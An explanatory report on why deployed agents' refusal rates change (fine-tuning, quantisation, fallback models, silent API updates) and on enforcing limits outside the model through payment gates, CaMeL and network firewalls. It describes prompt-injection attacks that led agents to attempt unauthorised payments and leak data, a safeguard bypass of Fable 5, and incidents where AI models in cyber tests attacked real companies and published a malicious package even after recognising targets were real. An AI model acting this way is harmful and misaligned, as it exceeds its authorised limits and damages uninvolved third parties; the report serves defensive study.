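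Before the training, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model was much more likely to begin its response by starting the task. Forcing the tuned model to begin every response with "I can't" made it refuse every harmful web task, which even the original model had not done, but cut its success on harmless ones from 22.4% to 10.3%. Hahm and colleagues then searched for openings that worked better. They report that these openings raised refusal rates by an average of 68.3% in web tasks and 44.6% in coding tasks, while lowering harmless performance by 1.8%. A company can therefore recover much of what the training removed if it tests for the loss.

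Training on harmless examples can also change how an agent behaves when nobody makes a harmful request. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers tuned Llama 3.3 70B on harmless examples of tool use and put it in scenarios where it could leak information. It leaked in 15.5% of runs, up from 4.6% before training. Models tuned on examples from a more adversarial set leaked in about 24% of runs, and filtering those examples made no meaningful difference. The scheming rate stayed at 0% in tests, so the damage was limited to particular situations. A good refusal rate on harmful requests wouldn't reveal the change, because these scenarios test whether an agent stays within its authorised task.

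### Compressing the model

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware may compress it to save memory. One method, quantisation, rounds each weight, often from 16 bits to 4 bits, which can represent only 16 values. Like the rounding differences between batches, this can change whether the model refuses when a refusal and an answer have nearly equal scores.

Compressing a model can make it refuse more or less often. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B refused more of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, while a 4-bit version of Qwen3 4B refused fewer of them. The two Qwen models in the study became slightly more compliant on a set of harmful requests. There was no sign that disguising a request changed the effect of compression. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes earlier work in which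 compression also weakened refusals in some cases and strengthened them in others.

Switching to a different model usually changes refusal rates more than compressing the same one. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models on harmful medical requests at three levels of precision. At 16 bits, refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a wider gap than any change from compression. Still, two models lost a substantial share of their refusals at 4 bits. The refusal rate of one of them, Meditron 7B, fell from 10.2% to 7.3%, a drop of only 2.9 percentage points but more than a quarter of its refusals.

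### Falling back to another model

Many applications send a request to a second model when the first is unavailable, and some do so when the first refuses. This changes the model for those requests, though the company may think of it as a way to keep the service running.

If the harness sends every refused request to a fallback model, a harmful request gets through unless both models refuse it. GPT-5.5 refused the RefusalBench control prompts every time, but GPT-5.4 Mini refused them only 10.7% of the time. If Mini were the fallback and behaved as it did when tested alone, about 89% of those requests would end without a refusal. With a fallback from Claude Opus to Sonnet 4.6, none of the same prompts would have got through, because both models refused them every time. These results are calculated from separate tests of each model, because Weidener and colleagues didn't test fallback.

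A fallback used only during outages affects fewer requests, but it can still dominate the failure rate. If a share s of requests goes to the second model, the overall rate is:

p = (1 − s) × p₁ + s × p₂

Suppose the company's main model fails to refuse 1% of improper requests (p₁), its fallback fails to refuse 89% (p₂), and 2% of requests reach the fallback. The overall failure rate is then 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 89%, or about 2.8%. The fallback accounts for nearly two thirds of these failures, despite handling only 2% of requests.

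The difference is likely to be largest when the backup is a small, cheap model. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, three large commercial models gave unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 4.3% of prompts on one benchmark. Small Qwen and Llama models gave unsafe answers to between 10.8% and 21.8%, and two very small reasoning models did so for about 55%.

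## Can a deployer tell that the model behind an API has changed?

When the accounts-payable company switches models, it knows that its old refusal tests may no longer apply. But the provider can also change the system while the company's code keeps requesting the same model name. A *silent update* is a change the provider makes without disclosure, a new version name or a new evaluation. Deployers can choose a model name that the provider promises to keep fixed, and they can detect some changes from outside for a few dollars a year. Neither precaution shows that the model still refuses the same requests.

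### What a model name fixes

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, while an alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat in service for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. The paper also quotes Google's documentation, according to which the "auto-updated alias" of a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version.

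It can be hard to tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Models overview* warned in 2025 that aliases typically moved to a new release within a week, and recommended specific versions for production. OpenAI's *Changelog* labels chat-latest a "snapshot", yet OpenAI changed the model behind it in June, August and October 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists gpt-6-astra as the only name for GPT-6 Astra. The name has no date, but OpenAI lists it as a snapshot and describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version".

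Even with a true snapshot, the software around the weights can change. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, but says that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. The classifiers matter most here because Claude's refusals in RefusalBench may have come largely from the access path, so a company could pin the model and still see the refusal rate change.

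OpenAI has made several such changes publicly. OpenAI's *Changelog* announced in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 runs about 40% faster on improved inference software, with the same weights. In September, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encode images. It kept both names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A company whose accounts-payable agent reads scanned invoices would need that advice, but would have to read the changelog to get it.

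System prompts and routing can also change without the provider intending it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates altered the system prompt of Grok, xAI's model, on the social network X. That year, infrastructure bugs also degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

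Different companies can also serve the same model differently. Abraham and Bucknall report that Together AI discloses that it serves the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same weights. Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have.

### How long a snapshot lasts

Pinning a snapshot works only until the provider retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Software can look up a model's shutdown date through the API. Anthropic gives every model ID its own retirement schedule.

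OpenAI's shutdown schedule doesn't always seem to match its notice policy. In October 2026 it announced that its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down three months later, although they appear to be generally available. The schedule doesn't include a reason for the shorter notice.

Hosts set their own dates for retiring a model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, while Amazon planned to keep it on Bedrock for another 143 days. A customer might gain time by moving to Bedrock, but would then have to test a different serving system.

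### Can anyone match the tested model to the one in use?

A provider's published safety results help a deployer only if they describe the model the deployer is using. Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders could verify this for nine companies that offer their own models through an API and seven that host other companies' models.

Their scorecard for the nine providers has 29 questions about version names, changelogs, retirement, safety reports, repeatability and outside monitoring. One researcher scored the public evidence, and the other checked whether it supported each score. OpenAI got the most points, 23 out of 37, Meta got the fewest, eight, and the average was 16.4. Cohere had a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to Cohere.

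The individual answers are more informative than the totals.

| What the provider offers publicly | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| A documented way to pin a snapshot | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A changelog that flags changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
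| A way to verify that the served model is the one tested | 0 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular model version | 0 |

Eight providers had a changelog, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) used it to report behaviour changes in existing versions. For every item that no provider satisfied, the researchers also searched for counterexamples in archived pages, software documentation and the appendices of safety reports.

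OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers call a model named gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't state which dated snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to fully linking its published results to the model customers call, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 identifies the released snapshot as the model it tested. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards.

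Even if a provider named the snapshot, a customer couldn't verify it. An API response usually includes a model name, but the provider supplies that name, and the customer has no independent way to check the weights, system prompt or filter behind it. The name may still be accurate. The scorecard measures disclosure, so a provider that scores zero may never have changed a snapshot.

Six of the seven hosts met three of four disclosure criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed numerical precision. Replicate had the strongest versioning. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester can record the hash and later request exactly that version. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run what the hash identifies, but its system is evidence that fixed deployments are technically possible.

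### Rules against outside testing

Outside testers could fill some of the gap, but providers' terms of service may discourage them. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere's terms do so explicitly, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI prohibit certain competitive uses, which the researchers think could include benchmarking.

The count of six is therefore broad. A company testing its own payments agent doesn't look much like a competitor, and the paper doesn't show a provider using these terms against an ordinary customer. The nearest case is Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off access to Claude for OpenAI, a direct rival. Press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But even an unclear rule could deter an independent auditor who wants to publish comparisons, and Abraham and Bucknall propose legal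 protection for testing in the public interest.

### Tracking log-probabilities

A customer can watch for changes without the provider's cooperation by repeating a question and comparing the answers. Comparing whole answers takes many queries, because the wording varies even when the model hasn't changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the probabilities of the answer's first token.

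Some APIs return the log-probability of each of the most likely next tokens, which is the natural logarithm of its probability. These numbers fluctuate slightly between identical requests because of the rounding effects described earlier, but their averages should stay stable if nothing changes. The method works as follows:

1. Every hour, send the one-letter prompt "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the leading candidates.
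2. Average each candidate's log-probability over the latest 24 queries, and separately over the 24 queries before those.
3. Calculate the average difference between the two windows, S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|, where n is the number of candidate tokens and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the two averages for token i.
4. Flag a change if S is above 1.0 and also at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint (one model as served by one provider).

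If a token's probability drops from 30% to 10%, its log-probability falls by about 1.1. An S of 1.0 therefore means the probabilities of the candidate tokens changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. This threshold is deliberately high to avoid false alarms when nobody can confirm the true answer.

The researchers followed 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because the weights are public. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but their hosts also had more suspected changes per endpoint, about 1.1 a year compared with 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Azure together. The 0.3 figure is based on only three changes.

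None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints triggered an alarm in nearly seven years of combined tracking. This is decent evidence that its pinned models stayed roughly the same, though changes below the alarm threshold could have gone undetected. A change introduced gradually over several weeks might also be too small from one day to the next to trigger an alarm.

In laboratory tests with deliberately altered models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Those tests compared each altered model directly with the original and did not apply the high threshold used on live services. Lightweight fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less, was harder to detect.

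### Looking for ties

Log-probability tracking requires an API that returns log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many providers. The border-input method, from Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 paper, needs only the text of the model's answer.

A *border input* is a prompt for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token of the response. Rounding can decide the tie even at temperature 0, so repeated runs produce different first tokens. Even a small change to the weights can break the tie, and then every run produces the same first token.

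To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different first tokens. The tester then runs each chosen prompt 50 times to record how often each token appears. Later checks use five prompts with three runs each, and compare the new frequencies with the recorded ones:

distance = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of recorded runs that produced token i, and qᵢ is its share in the new runs. If two tokens each appeared in half of the recorded runs, three new runs that split two to one give a distance of 0.17, and three identical tokens give 0.5. An unchanged model would produce three identical tokens 25% of the time in this case, so seeing them on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance of an unchanged model doing this on all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

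In the live trial, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. They found eight changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public announcement by Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

| | Log-probability tracking | Border inputs |
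|---|---|---|
| What the API must allow | Log-probabilities in the response | Temperature 0 and a visible first token |
| Where it can work | 23% of 710 endpoints | 78% of 131 endpoints |
| Yearly cost of hourly checks, at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| Chance of scoring an altered model above an unaltered one, in laboratory tests | About 92% | About 90% |
| Live trial | 189 endpoints, hourly, over four months | 53 endpoints, daily, 23 days |
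| Suspected changes | 37 | 8 |

On the cheaper endpoints in the live trial, hourly border-input checks would cost about $0.52 a year, plus less than a cent to find the prompts. Older text-only methods cost much more, and the best of them came close to the same accuracy in the laboratory at $67 a year.

Limited API access is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities and doesn't accept a custom temperature, so neither method works on it as designed. Some services also hide a reasoning model's first tokens, which kept the border-input method from working for two models on Amazon Bedrock.

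### What an alarm leaves open

The change behind an alarm may be harmless. In one of the 37 suspected cases, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts numbers into text. Faster inference software could also trigger an alarm by shifting the probabilities, without making any practical difference to refusals.

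A lack of alarms is only weak evidence that refusals haven't changed. If the provider loosens the filter that blocks fraudulent requests, the first token of the response to "x" stays the same, because that prompt never triggers the filter. The monitoring prompts also contain no tools, and they could easily miss a fault that affects only long documents or a small share of traffic. A provider could also recognise the monitoring queries and answer them consistently while changing everything else, though getting caught would hurt its reputation.

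Customers may also never learn what caused an alarm. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about some earlier alarms, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. An alarm is a reason to rerun the refusal tests, but it can't replace them.

### A frozen model or a patched one

Providers have good reasons to change a live system, such as blocking a newly discovered jailbreak, fixing a bug, or serving more customers at lower cost. Urgent safety fixes are the hardest to reconcile with keeping a model unchanged, because waiting for every customer to test a fix would leave the weakness open.

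Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company's frozen model gets 200 improper requests a year and fails to refuse 1% of them, or two. Then a jailbreak that always works on that model spreads online, and ten of the 200 requests use it. The frozen model now lets through about 12. A patched model that blocks the jailbreak but fails to refuse 3% of all improper requests lets through six, so it is better overall even though it is less reliable at refusing ordinary improper requests. If nobody at the company uses the jailbreak, the frozen model is better, with two failures instead of six. The company can measure the 3% by testing the patched model, but it can only guess how many people will use the jailbreak.

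Anthropic keeps the weights fixed under each model ID, while the classifiers around them can change. This lets Anthropic respond to a new attack without replacing the model, but customers can't pin the classifiers, which are the most easily patched part of the system.

Freezing a model for a long time has its own risk. OpenAI's *Deprecations* labels models that no longer receive updates "legacy" and recommends that developers move to newer ones. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can keep the weights, software and settings unchanged for as long as it likes, but it must find and fix new weaknesses itself.

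## What can be enforced whatever the model does, and what still rests on refusal?

The accounts-payable company can't freeze its provider's filters, and the provider will eventually retire even a pinned model, but the company can take some decisions away from the model. If ordinary software decides whether a payment goes out, that decision no longer depends on how often the model refuses. Payments suit this approach because a few fixed rules can catch most of the bad ones. The company still has to rely on the model refusing to write a letter that covers up a false invoice, because no fixed rule can recognise such a letter and the clerk has it as soon as the model writes it.

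### Limits outside the model

The simplest limit is to withhold credentials the agent doesn't need. An agent that only drafts emails doesn't need a bank login, and without one it can't pay anybody, whichever model runs it. For an agent that makes payments, the company could ask its bank for a login that can pay only accounts on a list the bank holds. Narrow credentials are harder to arrange for general-purpose agents, which may summarise a file and query company data in the same session. O'Reilly suggests that such an agent should hold no dangerous credential permanently. Instead, it would request permission for each action, and software would grant or deny the request and withdraw any permission straight after the action.

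A firewall can limit where data goes by letting the agent's machine reach only the bank, the mail server and the model's provider. This matters most when the agent can run code it writes itself, since that code could bypass the tools and open its own connections. Someone has to keep the list of allowed addresses up to date, which Salesforce had failed to do.

Typed tool calls let code check an agent's proposed action. Another language model would have to interpret an output like "please pay the Acme invoice", but a typed call has named fields, such as an invoice number and an amount, which code can compare with the company's records. The model may still copy a wrong amount from an email, so O'Reilly recommends checking the amount against those records and ignoring the figure in the email.

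### A gate for the payment tool

The company can now put an action gate between the agent and the bank. The gate holds the bank credential, so the agent can't pay anyone except through the gate.

```
function check_payment(call):
    invoice = ledger.find(call.invoice_id)
    if invoice is missing:                    return REJECT

    payee = register.find(invoice.supplier_id)
    if payee is missing:                      return REJECT
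    if call.account != payee.account:         return REJECT

    if call.amount <= 0:                      return REJECT
    if call.amount != invoice.balance_owed:   return REJECT

    if call.amount > 10,000 and
       no second approval exists for this
       invoice, account and amount:           return HOLD

    return ALLOW

if check_payment crashes:                     REJECT
```

The software locks the invoice from the check until the payment goes through, so two simultaneous calls can't both pay it. A held payment waits until a second person approves it in a separate system that the agent can't use.

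If a dishonest clerk asks the agent to pay a supplier at a new bank account, the gate rejects the call, even if the clerk's story is plausible and the model complies. The clerk also can't split a $40,000 payment into four to stay under the limit, because each payment has to equal the full balance.

The guarantee is this: for every output the model could produce, the agent makes no payment unless the account is the registered account of a supplier, the amount equals what the ledger shows owing on one of that supplier's invoices, and a second person has approved any amount above $10,000. It depends on three assumptions:

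1. Every payment the agent can make goes through the gate. The agent has no other tool, credential or way of running code that reaches the bank.
2. The code implements the rules correctly and blocks the payment if anything goes wrong.
3. The agent can't change the supplier register, the ledger or the approval records.

The third assumption is easy to break in an accounts office. If the agent reads each invoice and also enters the balance in the ledger, the gate only compares one of the model's figures with another. A person, or a separate system that matches invoices with orders and deliveries, has to enter the balance.

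*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) states the general result as a theorem. If a gate is correct and deterministic, contains no language model, and checks every action, no sequence of model outputs can make the system execute an action the gate denies. The theorem follows almost directly from its conditions, so the practical work is meeting them.

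Designers can choose whether the gate blocks or allows a call when it crashes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, built similar gates for an airline's customer-service agent and allowed the call if a gate crashed, so that bugs wouldn't block legitimate work. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but with real payments, an attacker who found an input that crashed the gate could bypass it.

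The guarantee still holds after a model swap because nothing in `check_payment` depends on which model wrote the call. Even if a new model proposed a hundred times as many bad payments, `check_payment` would reject every one that broke the rules. If the new model fills in the fields wrongly, legitimate payments fail until someone fixes the problem, but no money is stolen.

### The same rules with a different model

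*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into rules for a gate. The researchers tested it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, using the same rules with two unrelated open-weight models. One rule allowed transfers only to payees the user had named or who appeared in the account's history.

| | Gemma 4 26B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
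| Attacks that succeeded without the gate | 46.5% | 44.1% |
| Runs in which the agent attempted the attacker's call, with the gate | 42.4% | 40.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded with the gate | 0% | 0% |
| Runs in which an injected payment went to a known payee, with the gate | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| Harmless tasks completed, without and with the gate | 79.2%, 70.8% | 37.5%, 35.4% |

Both agents kept trying to make the attacker's payment, and the gate stopped every attempt. The Gemma agent tried to make the attacker's call in 183 runs, including runs from a further set of attacks adapted to the defence, and the gate blocked the call in all of them.

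The rules allowed the payments in the row on known payees, and the Llama agent made them almost three times as often as Gemma. They came to $41,250, including four transfers of $10,000 in a task where the user had only asked a question. The money didn't reach the attacker, but a company would still want it back. The payment gate above would have rejected these transfers unless the payee was owed exactly that amount on an invoice. In general, though, how much harm an agent does within the rules depends on the model, so a model swap still calls for testing this.

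The researchers work for the company that developed the gate, and the banking suite has only 16 user tasks. A separate test in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) supports the same conclusion. When the context contained a forged record, three OpenAI models attempted a forbidden call in 99.4% to 100% of trials, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. A check outside the models rejected every unauthorised call. The test measured attempts without running a complete system. Under those conditions, switching from Haiku to GPT-5.1 would have removed every refusal without changing the outside check.

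Gates can also block much legitimate work. Yu and colleagues report that gating cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 90.5% to 14.3% on AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack. Those tasks often require the agent to act on a name or address it finds while reading. Following an injected instruction involves the same behavior, so the rules couldn't separate the two. An accounts office has an advantage because it keeps a register of suppliers, which the gate can use to accept an account number that the clerk never typed.

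### Keeping instructions and data apart

By the time a gate checks a call, an attacker's text may already have influenced the model that proposed it. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps such text away from the model that chooses the actions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no invoices, emails or web pages. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
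2. As the program runs, it stores each tool's result in a variable. The planning model never sees the contents.
3. When a step requires someone to read untrusted text, the program passes the text to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The software that runs the program tracks where every value came from, and can check rules about this before each call. A rule might forbid sending private data to anyone not authorised to read it.

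Suppose a clerk asks the agent to confirm to a supplier the amount on its latest invoice. The planning model writes a program that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the supplier's address in the register and sends one email. Hidden text in the invoice contains an instruction to send every supplier's bank details to an outside address. The quarantined model may be misled by this and return nonsense instead of an amount, which the program might then email to the supplier. But the program has no step that reads the bank details or sends a second email.

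Untrusted text can still change values and affect which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program pays overdue invoices immediately, a false due date could trigger an early payment. CaMeL therefore also needs rules on individual calls.

Other researchers have built on the same idea. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes FIDES, a design that also hides untrusted results in variables. FIDES treats anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data as untrusted. To compare designs, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses a policy that treats a tool call as safe if the model generated it from trusted sources.

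This separation reduces the number of tasks agents complete. Yu and colleagues report that in the original CaMeL results, task completion fell by 3 to 32 percentage points depending on the model, and from 84% to 77% in the headline configuration. On a different benchmark, in which a central agent delegates professional tasks to four others, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.6 points over five models, and a loss of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for results it has never seen, so the researchers had to add the format of each result to the tool descriptions. *ToolFence* (2026) also found that CaMeL was significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

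The guarantee also covers only a single agent. In one experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a central agent to send a coworker a summary of job applications. A database agent fetched the applications, and the central agent had them summarised and included the summary in its instructions to a notification agent. All three agents used CaMeL. But a malicious instruction in the database survived in the summary, and the notification agent's planning model treated it as a request from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

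The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. They then ran 949 attacks on each of the five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the extended design.

The average hides large differences between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 but never on GPT-5.5. So a newer model can resist known attacks very well on its own, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that adaptive attackers have got past every frontier model in large-scale testing. The extended design's protection comes from how the software handles untrusted text, so it should also hold against untried attacks, as long as that software has no bugs.

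### What a correct gate lets through

A correct gate still allows payment of a registered supplier's false invoice if a dishonest clerk has recorded the delivery, because the ledger then shows the balance as owed. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish *authorisation security*, which means preventing actions the rules forbid, from overall safety, and claim only authorisation security for their design. A user with permission to send email can still send a harmful message.

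In one of the runs by Yu and colleagues, the Llama agent followed an attacker's instruction to email a user's passport and credit-card numbers. The user had named the recipient's address in the same request, but for a different purpose. The written policy allowed such emails to addresses the user had named, so the gate did not block this one.

Rules also go out of date when tools change. If the company adds a tool that changes the date or recipient of a scheduled payment, a gate that checks only the original payment tool won't check those changes. Renaming an argument can be worse, because the gate may appear to work. Suppose a rule forbids payments when the field `recipient` contains an unknown payee, and an update renames the field to `payee_account`. The rule then has no `recipient` value to check, so it lets every payment through.

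Yu and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in their Slack tests, where one rule read an argument that its tool didn't have. The attacker's calls succeeded in 15 of 105 runs with the faulty rule and in none after a repair, although the repair cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. It is safer to write a rule as a condition that a call has to meet, as in the payment gate above. If the account field disappears, the comparison with the register fails and the gate rejects the call.

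Badly written rules are common even before tools or models change. When Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from an airline's policy without running their checks, eight of the 14 resulting rules couldn't function. A rule for a retail agent blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login. Reddy and colleagues audited four handwritten gates and found that one was right in all 161 of its rejections and another in only 5%. Clerks who are often wrongly blocked will soon look for a way round the gate.

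A second model can serve as the gate and judge requests that fixed rules can't, but it will sometimes make mistakes, and an attacker's text may fool both models. Yu and colleagues replaced their fixed-rule gate with a model that read the conversation and approved or rejected each change. With one such model, the airline agent completed 38% of tasks on all five attempts, compared with 32% under fixed rules, though the difference could be chance. With a different model run on local hardware, the figure was 16%. A model can therefore work well as the gate, but a company that switches to a different one has to test the gate again.

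### Combining certain and uncertain checks

Most real systems will combine fixed rules with checks that sometimes fail. In their May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Before the agent acts, software can compare its plan with the user's request and the company's policy. Once software has current information about the world, it can check whether conditions match those the agent was approved for. Whether the action goes as planned becomes clear only while it is happening.

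Each layer in their design has a contract under which it provides a guarantee, with a stated probability, if its assumption holds. That guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The guarantee needs a probability even if the layer gives a definite yes or no on every request, because over many requests some of those answers will be wrong.

If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that each guarantee holds, then

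P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

This bound holds even if the layers tend to fail together. Suppose, with invented figures for the accounts office, that 99% of the payment requests the agent acts on are honest, the register and ledger are right for 99.8% of payments, and 99.99% of payments execute correctly. Then at least 98.79% of payments are right in all three respects. Perfecting the payment software would raise that minimum by only 0.01 percentage points. Most of the remaining risk comes from dishonest requests, which refusals and human judgement can still help reduce.

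The claim that every agent needs exactly three layers is less convincing for office software. The paper's main example is a care robot, whose last layer limits things like speed and force during movement, and an accounts agent has no close equivalent. Bensalem and colleagues also say that keeping such guarantees valid when the deployment changes is an open problem. Until someone solves it, the company can use the formula to find its weakest layer, but shouldn't assume that last year's 99% figure still holds.

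### A boundary in the prompt and a boundary in the network

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case where a limit was stated but not enforced. In the tests, Claude models had to break into fictional companies' computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment.

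Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026 and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. Three organisations were affected:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning eventually identified the company as real in all four runs, but it didn't stop.
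- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials the model then used. The model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that it was still in a simulation.
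- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it found evidence that the target was real, it ended the attack.

A firewall that blocked outside connections would have prevented all of this, regardless of the model. The prompt told the models that no real computers were within reach. That statement couldn't block anything, and it may have made matters worse, because it was part of the reason the models treated real computers as part of the exercise. A refusal depends on how the model interprets its situation, so a false statement about the surroundings can remove a refusal that an accurate one would have produced. Anthropic acknowledges that a prompt disclosing the internet access might have changed the models' behaviour.

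The models' refusals were only partly to blame. The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses on released models, which it believes would have blocked the attacks. The models had also been explicitly instructed to attack. After the network boundary failed, the third attack ended only because the model decided to stop. Anthropic avoids drawing strong conclusions from the differences between the three models because the incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

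The accounts-payable company could make the same mistake by writing "you cannot pay new suppliers" in the system prompt while the bank credential still allows those payments. To find out which limits are enforced, someone has to try to break them directly, without the model. Running a short script on the agent's machine to try to reach an outside website would have exposed the fault in Anthropic's tests.

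### When the text itself is the harm

Controls outside the model work best when harm requires an action. The table lists some ways the accounts-payable agent could cause harm, starting with the ones that code can check most easily.

| Harm | What code can check | What code can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a fraudster's account | Whether the account is in the register | Whether someone tricked a colleague into changing the register |
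| Payment of a false invoice | Whether the ledger shows that amount owing | Whether the delivery record is honest |
| Bank details emailed to an outsider | Whether the recipient is on an approved list | Whether an approved recipient should have them |
| Promise to pay a supplier early | Who receives the email | Whether the clerk may make that promise |
| Letter covering up a false invoice | Almost nothing | Whether the letter is a lie |

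In the last row, there is no permission to withdraw. The clerk is allowed to use the agent and receive text from it, and can paste the letter into a private email account. The company could have someone read every letter, but otherwise it relies on the model to refuse or a filter to block the text. The same goes for weapon-making instructions and working attack code. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, one injected instruction was only to recommend a hotel, so the gate had no tool call to block.

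A provider can withhold the whole model from people it doesn't trust, and Anthropic has done so. It released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners and released Fable 5 to the public with more safeguards: training to decline dangerous requests, classifiers that block requests and answers, and monitoring for misuse. Without those safeguards, a public release would not have been defensible.

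According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a second model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), who was sending Fable 5 a short message every minute or so, lost access about four and a half hours after the order arrived and got an error message directing him to Opus 4.8. A company with an agent on Fable 5 would have had to change models that evening with no time to repeat its refusal tests, but a payment gate would have kept working with the replacement.

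In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic traces the cause to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It objected that if recalling a model over one narrow bypass became the general standard, nearly all new releases would stop. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders mainly have Anthropic's side.

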